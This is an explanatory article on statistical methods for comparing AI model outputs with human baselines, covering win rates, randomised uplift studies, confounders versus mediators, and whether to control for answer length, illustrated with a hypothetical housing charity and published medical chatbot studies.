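# Controlling confounds in evaluations that compare AI model outputs with human baselines

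## What human–model comparisons measure and how they go wrong

Researchers often judge an AI model by comparing its work with people's. They ask readers to choose between a student's essay and a model's, give a model the same exam as a group of doctors, or test whether programmers finish sooner with an AI assistant than without one. Much of this work depends on a human baseline, which is human performance on a task, measured for comparison with a model's.

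A human–model comparison usually aims to measure one difference between the two, called the target difference, but they seldom differ in only one way. The model may write longer, more neatly formatted answers, while the person may have had twenty minutes, no reference books and little reason to try hard. Any of these could produce a gap in the results that readers attribute to ability. Controlling confounds means designing or analysing the comparison so that such differences are not mistaken for the target difference.

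### Three designs

A hypothetical housing charity can illustrate all three designs. It answers letters from tenants and wants to know what a language model could do for it.

In a blind preference test, judges choose between outputs, or rate them, without knowing which are human. For example, the charity picks 100 letters and gets two replies to each, one from an adviser and one from the model. Advisers at another office read every pair, unlabelled, and choose the reply they would rather send. The test compares outputs by source, meaning whether a person or a model produced them. The unit is the letter with its pair of replies, and the outcome is the judge's choice. Adding judges increases the number of choices but not the number of letters. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, had each model attempt 220 tasks three times and had three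 experts compare each attempt with a human professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model on the same 220 tasks.

The usual summary is the win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons in which judges prefer one side's output. It depends on how ties are counted. Suppose the judges prefer the model's reply for 40 letters, prefer the adviser's for 40 and call 20 even. The model's win rate is 40% if ties count as losses, 50% if they count as half a win and 60% if they count as wins. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, scores an output 1 for a win or a tie and 0 for a loss. Under that rule the adviser would also score 60%, so a score of 50% no longer means the two sides are equal.

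For an expert-baseline benchmark, the charity writes 60 questions on housing law with agreed answers, sets them to the model and to 15 solicitors, and compares the model's accuracy with the solicitors'. The unit is one attempt at one question, by the model or a solicitor, and the outcome is whether the answer is right. The charity must also choose which human figure to compare with the model's. If the solicitors average 70% and the best of them reaches 88%, a model at 80% scores above the average solicitor but below the best. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for a justification whenever the human figure is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's.

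An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance. The charity takes 120 trainees and randomly selects 60 who may use the model. All of them answer the same ten letters, and a supervisor who does not know who had access scores their work out of 100. The study compares trainees with and without access, with the trainee as the unit and the score as the outcome. The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI, when it uses the word, means a change from one model version to the next. The word also suggests improvement, though access may make no difference or do harm.

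### Potential outcomes

Suppose a trainee, Ana, would score Y(1) with the model and Y(0) without it. Statisticians call these scores her potential outcomes, and the effect of access on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). In the study, she works under only one condition, so she gets only one of the two scores. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

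Having Ana do the letters twice would work under two assumptions that Holland describes: her response does not depend on when she is tested, and the first round does not affect the second. Both are plausible for a light switch, but the second fails for a trainee, who remembers the letters from the first round.

Studies usually estimate the average effect over a whole population instead of the effect on Ana alone. This average effect is written E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average, and it equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. The two averages can be estimated from different people, using some trainees' scores with the model and other trainees' scores without it. The table illustrates what can go wrong with six invented trainees. It lists both potential outcomes for each of them, which no real study could do.

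| Trainee | Y(0), without the model | Y(1), with the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| Ben | 76 | 80 | 4 |
| Cleo | 72 | 76 | 4 |
| Dev | 56 | 60 | 4 |
| Eve | 52 | 56 | 4 |
| Finn | 48 | 52 | 4 |

Access is worth four points to everyone. Now let the trainees choose for themselves, and suppose that the three strongest, being keen, take up the model. They average 80 with it, the other three average 52 without it, and the charity sees a gap of 28 points. When the effect is the same for every unit, as here, Holland shows that the observed gap splits into two parts:

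observed gap = average effect + (average Y(0) of those who used the model − average Y(0) of those who did not)

Substituting the trainees' scores gives 28 = 4 + (76 − 52). The 24-point difference in brackets existed before anyone used the software.

### What randomisation secures

If access to the model is assigned at random, keenness and skill don't affect who gets it, and the bracketed term averages out to zero. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with research assistants who misread their instructions and treat the wrong group. In a large enough randomised experiment, the mistake would not change the result, because either group could have taken the other's place. They call this exchangeability.

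It holds on average over many draws, but not in every draw. There are 20 ways to pick three of the six trainees, and the mean of the 20 resulting estimates is exactly 4, but a single estimate can be far from 4. If Ana, Dev and Finn get the model, they average 65.3 and the others average 66.7, so access appears to do slight harm. Larger samples reduce this kind of error, but not the 24 points that came from letting people choose. Randomised studies of AI access also have other weaknesses, such as control participants who secretly use a model.

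Experimenters can randomly assign people access to a model, but they can't randomly assign an author to a finished text. If an adviser wrote a reply, anything the model wrote instead would be a different text. Holland illustrates the general point with a student who does well on an exam. She may have done well because her teacher coached her, and an experimenter could have withheld the coaching. Attributing her result to her being a woman is different, because nobody can assign that to her or take it away. "An attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment," he writes, so all that remains is an association between the attribute and the result. The authorship of a finished text is an attribute in this sense.

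Changing the unit from the text to the task is a partial remedy. Let Y(1) be the rating that a letter's reply receives when the model writes it, and Y(0) the rating when an adviser does. Unlike a trainee, a letter is not changed by the first attempt, so the charity can collect both replies to the same letter and remove its difficulty from the comparison. However, the comparison measures the combined effect of using this model with these settings and tools instead of this adviser in the time she had. Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and "human" describes that other cause very loosely.

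### Confounders, mediators and moderators

Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, define confounders as variables that influence both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose the charity skips the experiment and looks at old files, in which a receptionist sent most of the hard letters to advisers and most of the easy ones to the model. Replies to easy letters earn an average rating of 8 out of 10 and replies to hard letters a 5, whoever writes them. If the model answered 80 easy letters and 20 hard ones, and the advisers answered 20 easy and 80 hard, the model averages 7.4 and the advisers 5.6, even though the true difference is zero. Difficulty is the confounder because it influenced both who answered each letter and how the reply was rated. Comparing easy letters with easy ones and hard letters with hard ones removes the gap.

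Statisticians have argued over the exact definition of a confounder. An older definition included any variable, fixed before the treatment, that is associated with both the treatment and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, reject it because controlling for some of these variables introduces bias. They define a confounder as a member of a set of variables that removes confounding when all of them are controlled for, but not when only some are. For most comparisons of people and models, "common cause" is close enough, but it is important that a confounder comes before the treatment.

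A mediator comes after the exposure, which here is the source of the reply. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) describes how the exposure "makes a difference in the mediator", which then affects the outcome. If the model writes longer replies than the advisers, and judges favour long replies, part of the effect of source on preference comes through length. Length is then one of the ways the model wins, whereas difficulty distorted the comparison without being an effect of the source. Whether a study should hold length constant depends on the estimand, the exact quantity the study is trying to estimate.

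A moderator changes the size or direction of an effect. Suppose judges prefer the model's reply to an adviser's for 70% of letters about repairs and 30% of letters about eviction. With 50 letters of each kind, the model's win rate is 50%. With 80 about repairs and 20 about eviction, it is 62%, although the model and the advisers are the same. Hernán and Robins, who call moderators effect modifiers, conclude that an average effect is always specific to a population with a particular mix of them.

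Whether a variable counts as a moderator can depend on the choice of scale. If access to a model lifts novices from 10% to 20% correct and veterans from 80% to 90%, both groups gain ten points, but the novices' score doubles while the veterans' rises by an eighth. A moderator may also be only a marker for something else, as years of service might be for practice with AI tools. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) therefore sets a stricter test for causal moderation, under which changing the moderator must itself change the effect. The charity could test whether practice has this role by teaching some trainees, before the study begins, to use the model well.

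In everyday use, "confound" is a much broader term than "confounder". Lancaster University's *Confound* (2019), a psychology glossary entry, applies it whenever a significant result has two or more explanations. A research-methods textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2016) counts any extraneous variable that differs on average between the conditions as a confounding variable. Reply length is a confound under both definitions, but under the strict definition of "confounder" it is a mediator. The distinction matters because readers expect analysts to adjust for a confounder, and adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study.

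### Four groups of unwanted differences

It helps to sort confounds, in the wide sense, by where they arise.

When people and a model answer the same letters, the length, format, tone and quality of the answers are mediators, because the source comes first and can affect all of them. Whether to control for quality depends on the question. A charity that wants to know which source gives better advice should not control for it, since quality is what the charity wants to measure. A psychologist who wants to know whether readers dislike machine prose as such would have to hold quality equal, because readers might otherwise choose the model's answers for their better advice, which would hide the dislike. Judges also don't separate these features. The expert graders in GDPval often considered structure, style and aesthetics along with correctness, so a win there reflects all of these. A benchmark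 with an answer key largely avoids this problem, but it measures only what the key can score.

The people and models being compared differ in skill, effort, time and tools. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to specify which human population serves as the reference, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for reporting the number of people in the baseline and any important differences between their test and the model's. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of professional experience, and their experts averaged 14 years. Researchers should describe the model's setup just as carefully. In the same study, the OpenAI models had web search and a tool for running code, while the researchers ran Claude, Anthropic's model, through its ordinary user interface to get its file-creation features. These choices are acceptable, but each changes what "the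 model" or "the human" refers to. If the charity's advisers write their replies hurriedly between phone calls, the study fairly compares the model with the service tenants now receive, but it is a poor comparison with what an adviser can do.

Judges' ratings can reflect their own tastes, and judges may recognise a text's source even without a label. GDPval removed model names from the file names but left style and content unchanged, and it concedes that graders may still have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A judge who guesses correctly can then favour or penalise the text because of its source. Taste can also bias ratings when judges don't guess the source, since someone who likes bullet points will favour whichever side uses them.

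The remaining group concerns which tasks are sampled. When the model and the humans answer different tasks, difficulty can confound the comparison, as it did in the receptionist's files. If the model never received a hard letter, the two cannot be compared on hard letters. Even when both answer the same tasks, the result depends on the mix of tasks. GDPval left out work that requires extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people, and it included the full context of each task in the request. Its win rates therefore apply to well-specified work at a computer.

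Selection can also bias a sample after the replies are written. Suppose the charity's newsletter prints every reply by the model, for novelty, but only the outstanding ones by advisers. Its readers would think the advisers far better, even if the two sources were equally good across all the letters. Keith and colleagues call a variable like being printed a collider, meaning a common effect of two other variables, here source and quality. Looking only at printed replies creates an association between source and quality that is absent from the full set.

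## What should be held equal, and why length is a hard case

The housing charity has a model's reply and an adviser's reply to each of its 100 letters, and it notices that the model's are longer. Whether it should correct for length depends on its estimand. It could choose from at least four, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

### Four estimands

The total effect is the difference it makes to use the model's reply instead of the adviser's. The model and the adviser each write as they normally would, so the extra words, the bullet points and the quality of the advice all count. A manager deciding who should answer next month's letters needs this figure, because tenants will receive the replies as written.

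The controlled direct effect is the difference that remains when both sources' replies have the same length and format. Let Y(s, l) be the rating that the reply to a letter would receive if source s wrote it in l words. The controlled direct effect at length l is E[Y(model, l) − Y(adviser, l)]. It suits a charity whose replies must fit on a printed card. The effect should be stated with the length, because it can change with length. For example, advisers might be half a point ahead at 100 words and half a point behind at 400.

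The effect of a source label is the difference in average ratings between judges who believe an adviser wrote a reply and judges who believe a model wrote the same reply. A charity deciding whether to tell tenants about the model would want to know this difference.

The fourth estimand is the difference in ability under equal conditions. The adviser and the model get the same letter, instructions and reference material, and comparable time, but their replies may differ in any way. This would help a charity decide whether to give its advisers more time instead of buying software.

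All four could differ for the same charity. Its model might beat the hurried advisers by 0.6 points, tie with them at 200 words, lose 0.4 points when judges know that a model wrote the reply, and trail well-rested advisers by 0.3 points.

### The argument for controlling length

Many researchers want to correct preference tests for length, for example by using length-controlled win rates. They argue that raw preference overstates the model's merit because judges favour longer text, length is not merit, and models write more than people.

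Judges often favour longer text. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, people comparing responses in Hindi for relevance preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time, though the longer responses may simply have been more relevant. Pairs that people rated as ties give better evidence of a length preference. When an AI judge picked a winner in such a pair, it picked the longer response in 68.7% of cases, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found the opposite tendency in automatic metrics of translation quality, which increasingly underrate translations as they get longer. A study therefore has to check whether its own judges favour longer text.

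The third premise is also sometimes false. In *CLEAR* (2025), language models rewrote people's arguments and cut their mean length from about 2,116 characters to about 1,779, yet the rewritten versions won 79% of the time. If judges prefer longer text, correcting for length in this case would raise the models' score.

The second premise is the weakest, partly because it can mean two things. It can mean that extra words do not in themselves make a reply better, which is true, since anyone can pad a reply. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that, in the comparison at hand, the content of the extra words does not make the longer replies better. This stronger claim is empirical and will often be false.

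*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to test the effect of length. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, then asked practising lawyers to choose between them. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and the lawyers preferred it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then kept the best answers and generated new versions of the weaker ones, making them longer than the best. In 300 comparisons by lawyers who had judged the original pairs, preference for the better answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

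A simple model divides the original preference into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving the two equations gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length thus accounts for about 66% of the better answers' original lead over chance, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 94%. Yang and colleagues do not call this share bias, because longer legal answers may contain more useful analysis and the regenerated answers may have changed in quality as well as length. In their original data, the lawyers preferred the better answer 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. The lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. If so, a correction that assumes every extra word has the same effect would misrepresent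 their preferences.

Calling a preference for longer outputs a bias requires a separate measure of quality. *Penalizing Length* defines the bias at a given length as the average predicted quality minus the true quality. It adds that an unbiased metric's average predictions should stay constant across lengths, but this follows only if true quality is also constant across lengths.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the effects of length and quality with two tests. AI judges compared an answer with a version lengthened mostly by filler, and a complete answer with one cut short. A judge that responds only to length prefers the longer text in both tests, while one that responds to quality prefers the complete answer but does not favour the padded one. Claude came closest to the second pattern. It slightly preferred the unpadded answers, scoring −0.12 where zero is indifference, and chose the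 complete answer 96% of the time. The same tests could be run on people.

### A warning or padding

Imagine that all 100 letters complain about repairs. The replies are equally good and 200 words long, except that some add 60 words warning the tenant not to stop paying rent while she waits, because the landlord could then try to evict her. Judges give a reply 7 with the warning and 6 without it.

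| Source | With the extra 60 words | Without them | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80 replies, rated 7 | 20 replies, rated 6 | 6.8 |
| Advisers | 20 replies, rated 7 | 80 replies, rated 6 | 6.2 |

The raw gap is 0.6 points. Both sources average 7 at 260 words and 6 at 200 words, so the gap at equal length is zero. A regression of rating on length and source would likewise estimate a sixtieth of a point for each extra word and no effect of source. Controlling for length has erased a real advantage, because a tenant who gets the model's reply is four times as likely to receive a warning that could save her home. An analyst who overlooked this might conclude that the model's lead was "only length".

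The 60 words could instead be padding that repeats the tenant's own letter back to her, which the judges happen to like. The numbers in the table would be the same, but the correct conclusion would be the opposite. The 0.6 points would reflect the judges' taste, and the model's replies would be no more useful than the advisers'.

No statistical method can separate the two cases using these data, because the data are identical. In both, the total effect on ratings is 0.6 and the controlled direct effect is zero. The cases differ in whether the extra rating point reflects a real benefit to the tenant. The charity needs other evidence to find that out, perhaps by asking a housing solicitor how much the 60 words help the tenant. It could also add filler to a random half of the replies. If ratings rose by a full point, the charity would know that its judges reward length, but not whether the warning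 was worthless.

Most real cases probably lie in between. If the extra words deserve half the credit that judges give them, the model's true advantage is 0.3 points. The raw gap overstates this advantage by as much as the equal-length gap understates it.

### Over-control and post-treatment bias

Adjusting for a mediator, as the analyst did with length in the warning case, is called over-control. The broader problem is post-treatment bias, in which controlling for something the treatment affected can make two groups differ even when randomisation had made them alike.

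*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) illustrates this with an experiment on 1,234 people. Participants read a short biography of Allison Eid, a justice on the Colorado Supreme Court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible US Supreme Court nominee. The participants were mostly Democrats, and the extra sentence lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. After reading, participants placed Eid on a political scale. When the researchers controlled for the distance between that placement and the participant's own position, the estimate shrank to −0.057. Among participants who saw themselves as close to Eid, it changed sign, to +0.257.

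The endorsement had made Eid seem more conservative, so people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than people who felt close to her without reading about it. The two groups were no longer comparable. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 35 had made the same mistake of conditioning on variables that the treatment could have affected.

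The same thing can happen with the length of replies. Suppose half the letters are clear and half are muddled. Replies to clear letters are rated 8 and replies to muddled ones 6, regardless of who writes them or how long they are. The model always writes 300 words, whereas advisers write 300 for a clear letter and 150 for a muddled one. Both average 7 overall. But a charity that compares only the 300-word replies will find that the model averages 7 and the advisers 8, because all the advisers' long replies answer clear letters. Comparing two replies to the same letter removes this bias, but not bias that comes from the writer's circumstances, such as how much time the adviser had that day.

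The charity can still reasonably want the controlled direct effect, but it can't expect to estimate that effect by adding length to a regression unless it has also measured whatever influences both length and ratings. Fixing the length before anyone writes avoids this problem, but it changes what the AI and the human writers produce.

Failing to control for length can also bias the comparison. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, wrote that for observational studies "no single course of action is appropriate". Bias can remain whether we adjust only for variables fixed before the treatment or for later ones too. In the receptionist's old files, nobody may have recorded how hard each letter was, and the length of the reply may be the best remaining clue. Controlling for length would then remove some of the confounding along with some of the effect.

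Even a variable that comes before the treatment can be a bad control. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) discuss one such case, M-bias, which the receptionist could also produce. Suppose she marks a letter urgent if she is busy or if the landlord is notorious. When busy, she sends more letters to the model, and replies about notorious landlords get lower ratings. The mark itself affects nothing, and the comparison across all letters is fair. But among urgent letters, all those from quiet days concern notorious landlords. Advisers handle more of these, so a comparison of urgent letters alone is biased against the advisers.

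Analysts can spot such traps by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. *Adjustments and their Consequences* (Greenland and Pearl, 2010) gives rules for telling from a diagram whether adjusting for a third variable will change an association. A diagram can show that length is a mediator, but someone still has to read the replies to see whether the extra words are a warning or padding.

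### Source as a bundle of features

The estimands above treat source as a single switch from human to model. One objection is that this switch is too vague to have a definite effect. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made the general point in 2016 by asking whether water kills. Fresh water is usually harmless, but water from London's Broad Street pump during the 1854 cholera outbreak could be deadly, so the question has no answer until someone specifies which water. He recommends adding detail until no important vagueness remains.

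The question "Does replacing advisers with a model improve the replies?" is vague in the same way, but the charity can largely fix that by describing the model, its instructions and the advisers. The phrase "at equal length" is harder to make precise, because an editor could shorten a 260-word reply to 200 words by cutting the warning, the padding or a little of everything, and each choice could have a different effect.

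*Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) rejects this kind of objection. Hernán and a colleague had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill-defined, because diet and exercise may lead to different death rates even if they produce the same weight. Pearl replies that the effect of a state does not depend on how the state came about. People can discuss how tyre pressure affects a bumpy ride without saying whether the temperature or the amount of air changed. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* adds that Hernán's approach would stop epidemiologists from treating obesity, high blood pressure or a BRCA1 gene variant as causes. In a later *Authors' Reply*, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) complain that the approach leaves unclear what an intervention is.

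Pearl's answer works well for tyres, because the ride depends on the current pressure, not on how the tyre reached it. It works less well for length, because judges never see length apart from words. An analyst can still follow Pearl by treating content as a separate variable and estimating the effect of 60 more words with content held fixed. But 60 words that add no content are padding by definition, so the analyst would learn nothing about the effect of warnings.

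Political scientists have faced a related problem with race, which experimenters cannot assign to a person. In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) propose dividing race into elements, some of which researchers can vary. They recommend either exposing people to a racial cue or studying variation in one element within a group. Their lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025), list the difficulties this approach is meant to ease: race cannot be manipulated, everything else comes after it, and it is unstable. Authorship poses similar difficulties, because almost every feature of a reply comes after the choice of author, and "the model" may be a different system next year.

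A reply's source can likewise be treated as a bundle that includes its length, layout, vocabulary, legal knowledge and typical mistakes. The charity could show judges the same reply with and without bullet points, or compare the model's own replies with and without the warning. It would learn about one element from each study, and the result might not carry over to other settings. Wasow and Sen cite research in which skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial categories do in Haiti, while the categories matter more in Guatemala.

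*When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), an early response to Sen and Wasow, endorses their move but suspects that it manipulates the conditions under which people perceive race instead of race or its elements. Weinberger (2023) makes a more specific objection in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, using a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers CVs under stereotypically Black or white names. The researchers chose those names because employers would take them as signs of race, and calling a name part of race doesn't explain that choice. Weinberger instead treats the name as a signal of the category. He compares the category to a painting's authenticity. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but can list an original as a forgery.

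This distinction is useful for text. An em dash may sway a judge only because it suggests that a model wrote the reply, in which case it acts as a signal. The warning about rent matters because of the information it gives the tenant, whoever wrote it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that researchers must decide whether a feature is part of the treatment before calling it a confounder. For example, names that people associate with Black Americans also trigger beliefs about social class. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, controlling for them removes part of the effect of race. In their view, the decision depends on a theory of what race is, and a study of discrimination also needs a view of what fair treatment requires.

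The charity faces the same kind of decision about length, though a less fraught one. If using the model would give the charity long, thorough replies, length is part of the treatment. If the model is wordy only because of a default setting that the charity will change, the comparison should use the new setting.

### When quality is the unwanted difference

In studies of whether judges favour or penalise a source as such, differences in quality are a confound. These studies can follow Weinberger's account of hiring. Race can affect hiring through qualifications, because earlier discrimination may have denied a candidate the chance to gain them, or directly, through the employer's response to the candidate's race. To test whether this employer discriminates, researchers hold qualifications fixed and vary the signal of race. In the charity's case, the quality of the reply corresponds to qualifications.

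The label estimand measures the effect of what a judge believes about a reply's author. If judges who believe that an adviser wrote a reply give it 7.0 on average, and those who believe that a model wrote the same reply give it 6.6, the model label lowers the average rating by 0.4 points, however good the reply is. The text is finished before this treatment begins, so its length and quality can't be consequences of the treatment and can safely be held equal. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, recommend a similar shift from actual traits to perceptions of them, partly because it reduces the danger of post-treatment bias.

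Whether a variable comes before or after the treatment depends on whose behaviour is under study. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) discuss the dispute over discrimination studies that include only people the police have arrested. In a study of how prosecutors respond to race, arrest precedes the treatment because it happens before the prosecutor sees the file. In a study of the whole justice system, arrest may be one of the treatment's effects.

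Labels work only if judges believe them. In the CV experiment, the researchers surveyed how people read each name and left out some, such as Jerome, that were disproportionately African-American but that respondents did not read that way. The charity could test its labels on a separate group of readers. Dropping the judges who disbelieved a label would bring back post-treatment bias, because the label affects who disbelieves it. Asking judges for their opinion of AI raises a similar problem. If they answer after seeing the label, it may change their answer, but if they answer before, the question may prime them to react differently. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off formally.

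Testing whether judges dislike machine prose is harder when the texts aren't labelled as human or machine. The texts must then differ in style but be equal in quality, and the measure of quality must not be affected by the dislike being tested. Suppose judges take a point off for machine prose, and a researcher uses their ratings to pair replies of equal quality. A model's reply that deserves a 7 gets a 6, and the researcher pairs it with an adviser's reply that deserves its 6. The judges like both equally, so the researcher finds no prejudice, even though the model's reply is better. It would be safer to pair replies by their number of legal errors, counted against a fixed answer key.

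## Length and formatting, and correction by regression

Medical researchers have run comparisons like the housing charity's, and they face the same difficulty with length. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 random questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer strangers' medical questions. A verified physician had already answered each one, and the researchers got a second answer from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals read each pair of answers unlabelled and in random order. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, and on five-point scales they rated it higher for quality (4.13 against 3.26) and empathy (3.65 against 2.15). The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words, while the physicians' averaged 52 words.

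Some of the extra words were useful. One person had splashed bleach into an eye. The physician replied that it sounded fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, and listed symptoms that need immediate attention, though with some repetition. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer. But for a lingering cough, two of the three preferred the physician, who suggested in a few lines that it might be mild asthma and that an inhaler was worth trying. The chatbot's much longer answer recommended fluids, a humidifier and seeing a doctor.

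Ayers and colleagues checked whether length explained the result by looking only at questions that physicians had answered at greater length. Longer physician answers did better, but evaluators still chose the chatbot most of the time. They chose it 71.4% of the time when the physician's answer was longer than the median, and 62.0% of the time (95% interval, 54.0% to 69.3%) when it was in the longest quarter. These figures imply that the chatbot won about 86% of comparisons with the shorter half of physicians' answers and about 81% with the next quarter.

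This check is weaker than it looks. A physician's answer needed only about 62 words to be in the longest quarter, whereas three-quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168. Most of the "long" physician answers were therefore probably still much shorter than the chatbot answers they were compared with. The physicians who wrote them may also have been more conscientious or known more about the question, so their better results can't be attributed to length alone.

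Ayers and colleagues concede that the evaluators, who were also co-authors, may have mistaken length for empathy. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had people and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors fared better than answers that were too short.

The answers also differed in more than length. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused 65 of the questions with 1,454 members of the public, who also found the chatbot more empathetic. Trained coders who did not know the source of each answer then scored the answers on 13 features. The chatbot's answers contained more reassurance, more attention to what the patient had written and more encouragement to follow up. The physicians' answers seemed far more hurried, with a score of 2.42 on a three-point scale against the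 chatbot's 1.11. Hurried writers use fewer words and also leave out things that patients value. Ruben and colleagues point out that volunteers answering strangers on a forum may not write as they would to their own patients.

### Pooled results

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies of empathy and pooled 13. Because the studies used different rating scales, the reviewers converted each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The pooled difference was 0.87 in favour of AI, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 1.20. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI answer would score above a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

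The average effect of 0.87 is a poor guide to what to expect in any particular clinic. The studies' results ranged from −0.99, in a dermatology study that favoured physicians, to 2.08, in a study of replies to patients' complaints. The forum study by Ayers and colleagues had the second-largest effect, at 1.91. The reviewers' measure of inconsistency, I², was 97%, which means that chance explains almost none of this variation. The reviewers judged nine of the 15 studies to have a moderate risk of bias and six a serious one, and only one study used a validated empathy scale.

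Pooling also can't remove a confound that the studies share. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed some of the same research and found an even larger difference in empathy, 1.02, from four studies. It also noted that the models' answers were longer and contained more information. But longer answers don't always do better. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT in advice on medicines, although their median answer was 77 words long and ChatGPT's was 186.

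One study in Howcroft and colleagues' review varied the length of the chatbot's answers. In *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions*, Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues (2024) put ten patients' questions to plastic surgeons, other clinicians and two versions of ChatGPT, which they also prompted for brief answers. Medical students rated all the chatbot answers together at 2.9 out of 5 for empathy and the clinicians' at 2.0. Howcroft and colleagues report that the full chatbot answers differed significantly from the clinicians' but the brief ones did not (P = 0.125).

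This result is weak evidence that length produces much of the apparent empathy. With only ten questions, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. Also, if one difference is significant and another is not, it does not follow that the two differ from each other. And a chatbot that has to be brief may cut its sympathetic remarks first, in which case the shorter answers would really be less empathetic. Surgeons who graded accuracy gave the brief answers 4.6 and all the chatbot answers together 4.5, so brevity did not seem to reduce accuracy.

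Howcroft and colleagues cite both this study and the one by Ayers and colleagues as evidence that restricting the length of a chatbot's answers reduces perceived empathy, but only Soroudi and colleagues restricted length. Ayers and colleagues selected longer answers by physicians, which is a different comparison and is open to the selection effects described above.

### Adding word count to a regression

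Another approach is to keep all the answers and estimate the effect of length statistically. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) did this in a comparison with better-matched conditions. The researchers built 12 cases from real glucose readings and invented patient histories. Six senior diabetes specialists in the UK each answered 24 questions about two of the cases, and a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered the same 144 questions. Each of the 288 answers was then rated by three of the specialists, none of whom had written it. Across the 864 ratings, the system averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the specialists 3.58.

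The system's answers averaged 211 words (SD 55), and the specialists' averaged 73 (SD 69). The researchers had suggested, but not required, that the specialists write 150 to 250 words. They suggested no length to the system, but its average fell within that range, while most of the specialists wrote far less.

To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a model that can be written in simplified form as:

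rating = a + b × source + c × words + d × (source × words) + rater and answer effects

Source is 1 for the system and 0 for a specialist. The coefficient c is the change in rating for each extra word in a specialist's answer, and c + d is the change for each extra word in the system's. The gap between the two sources at l words is b + d × l. The rater effects allow for strict and lenient raters, and the answer effects allow for three people having rated the same text.

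For overall quality, neither c nor d differed significantly from zero, so Guo and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that length explained the difference. The true coefficients may still not be zero. But a slope of 0.001 points per word, for example, would account for only 0.14 points of the 0.78-point difference over the average gap of 138 words.

A more serious concern is that much of the overlap between the specialists' and the system's answer lengths probably came from one specialist. This person averaged 191 words, and because all six specialists wrote 24 answers each, the other five must have averaged about 49. The regression included effects for the rater and the answer, but not for the specialist who wrote it. Its estimate of the effect of length therefore partly compares one wordy specialist with five terse ones, who may also have differed from that person in knowledge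 or manner.

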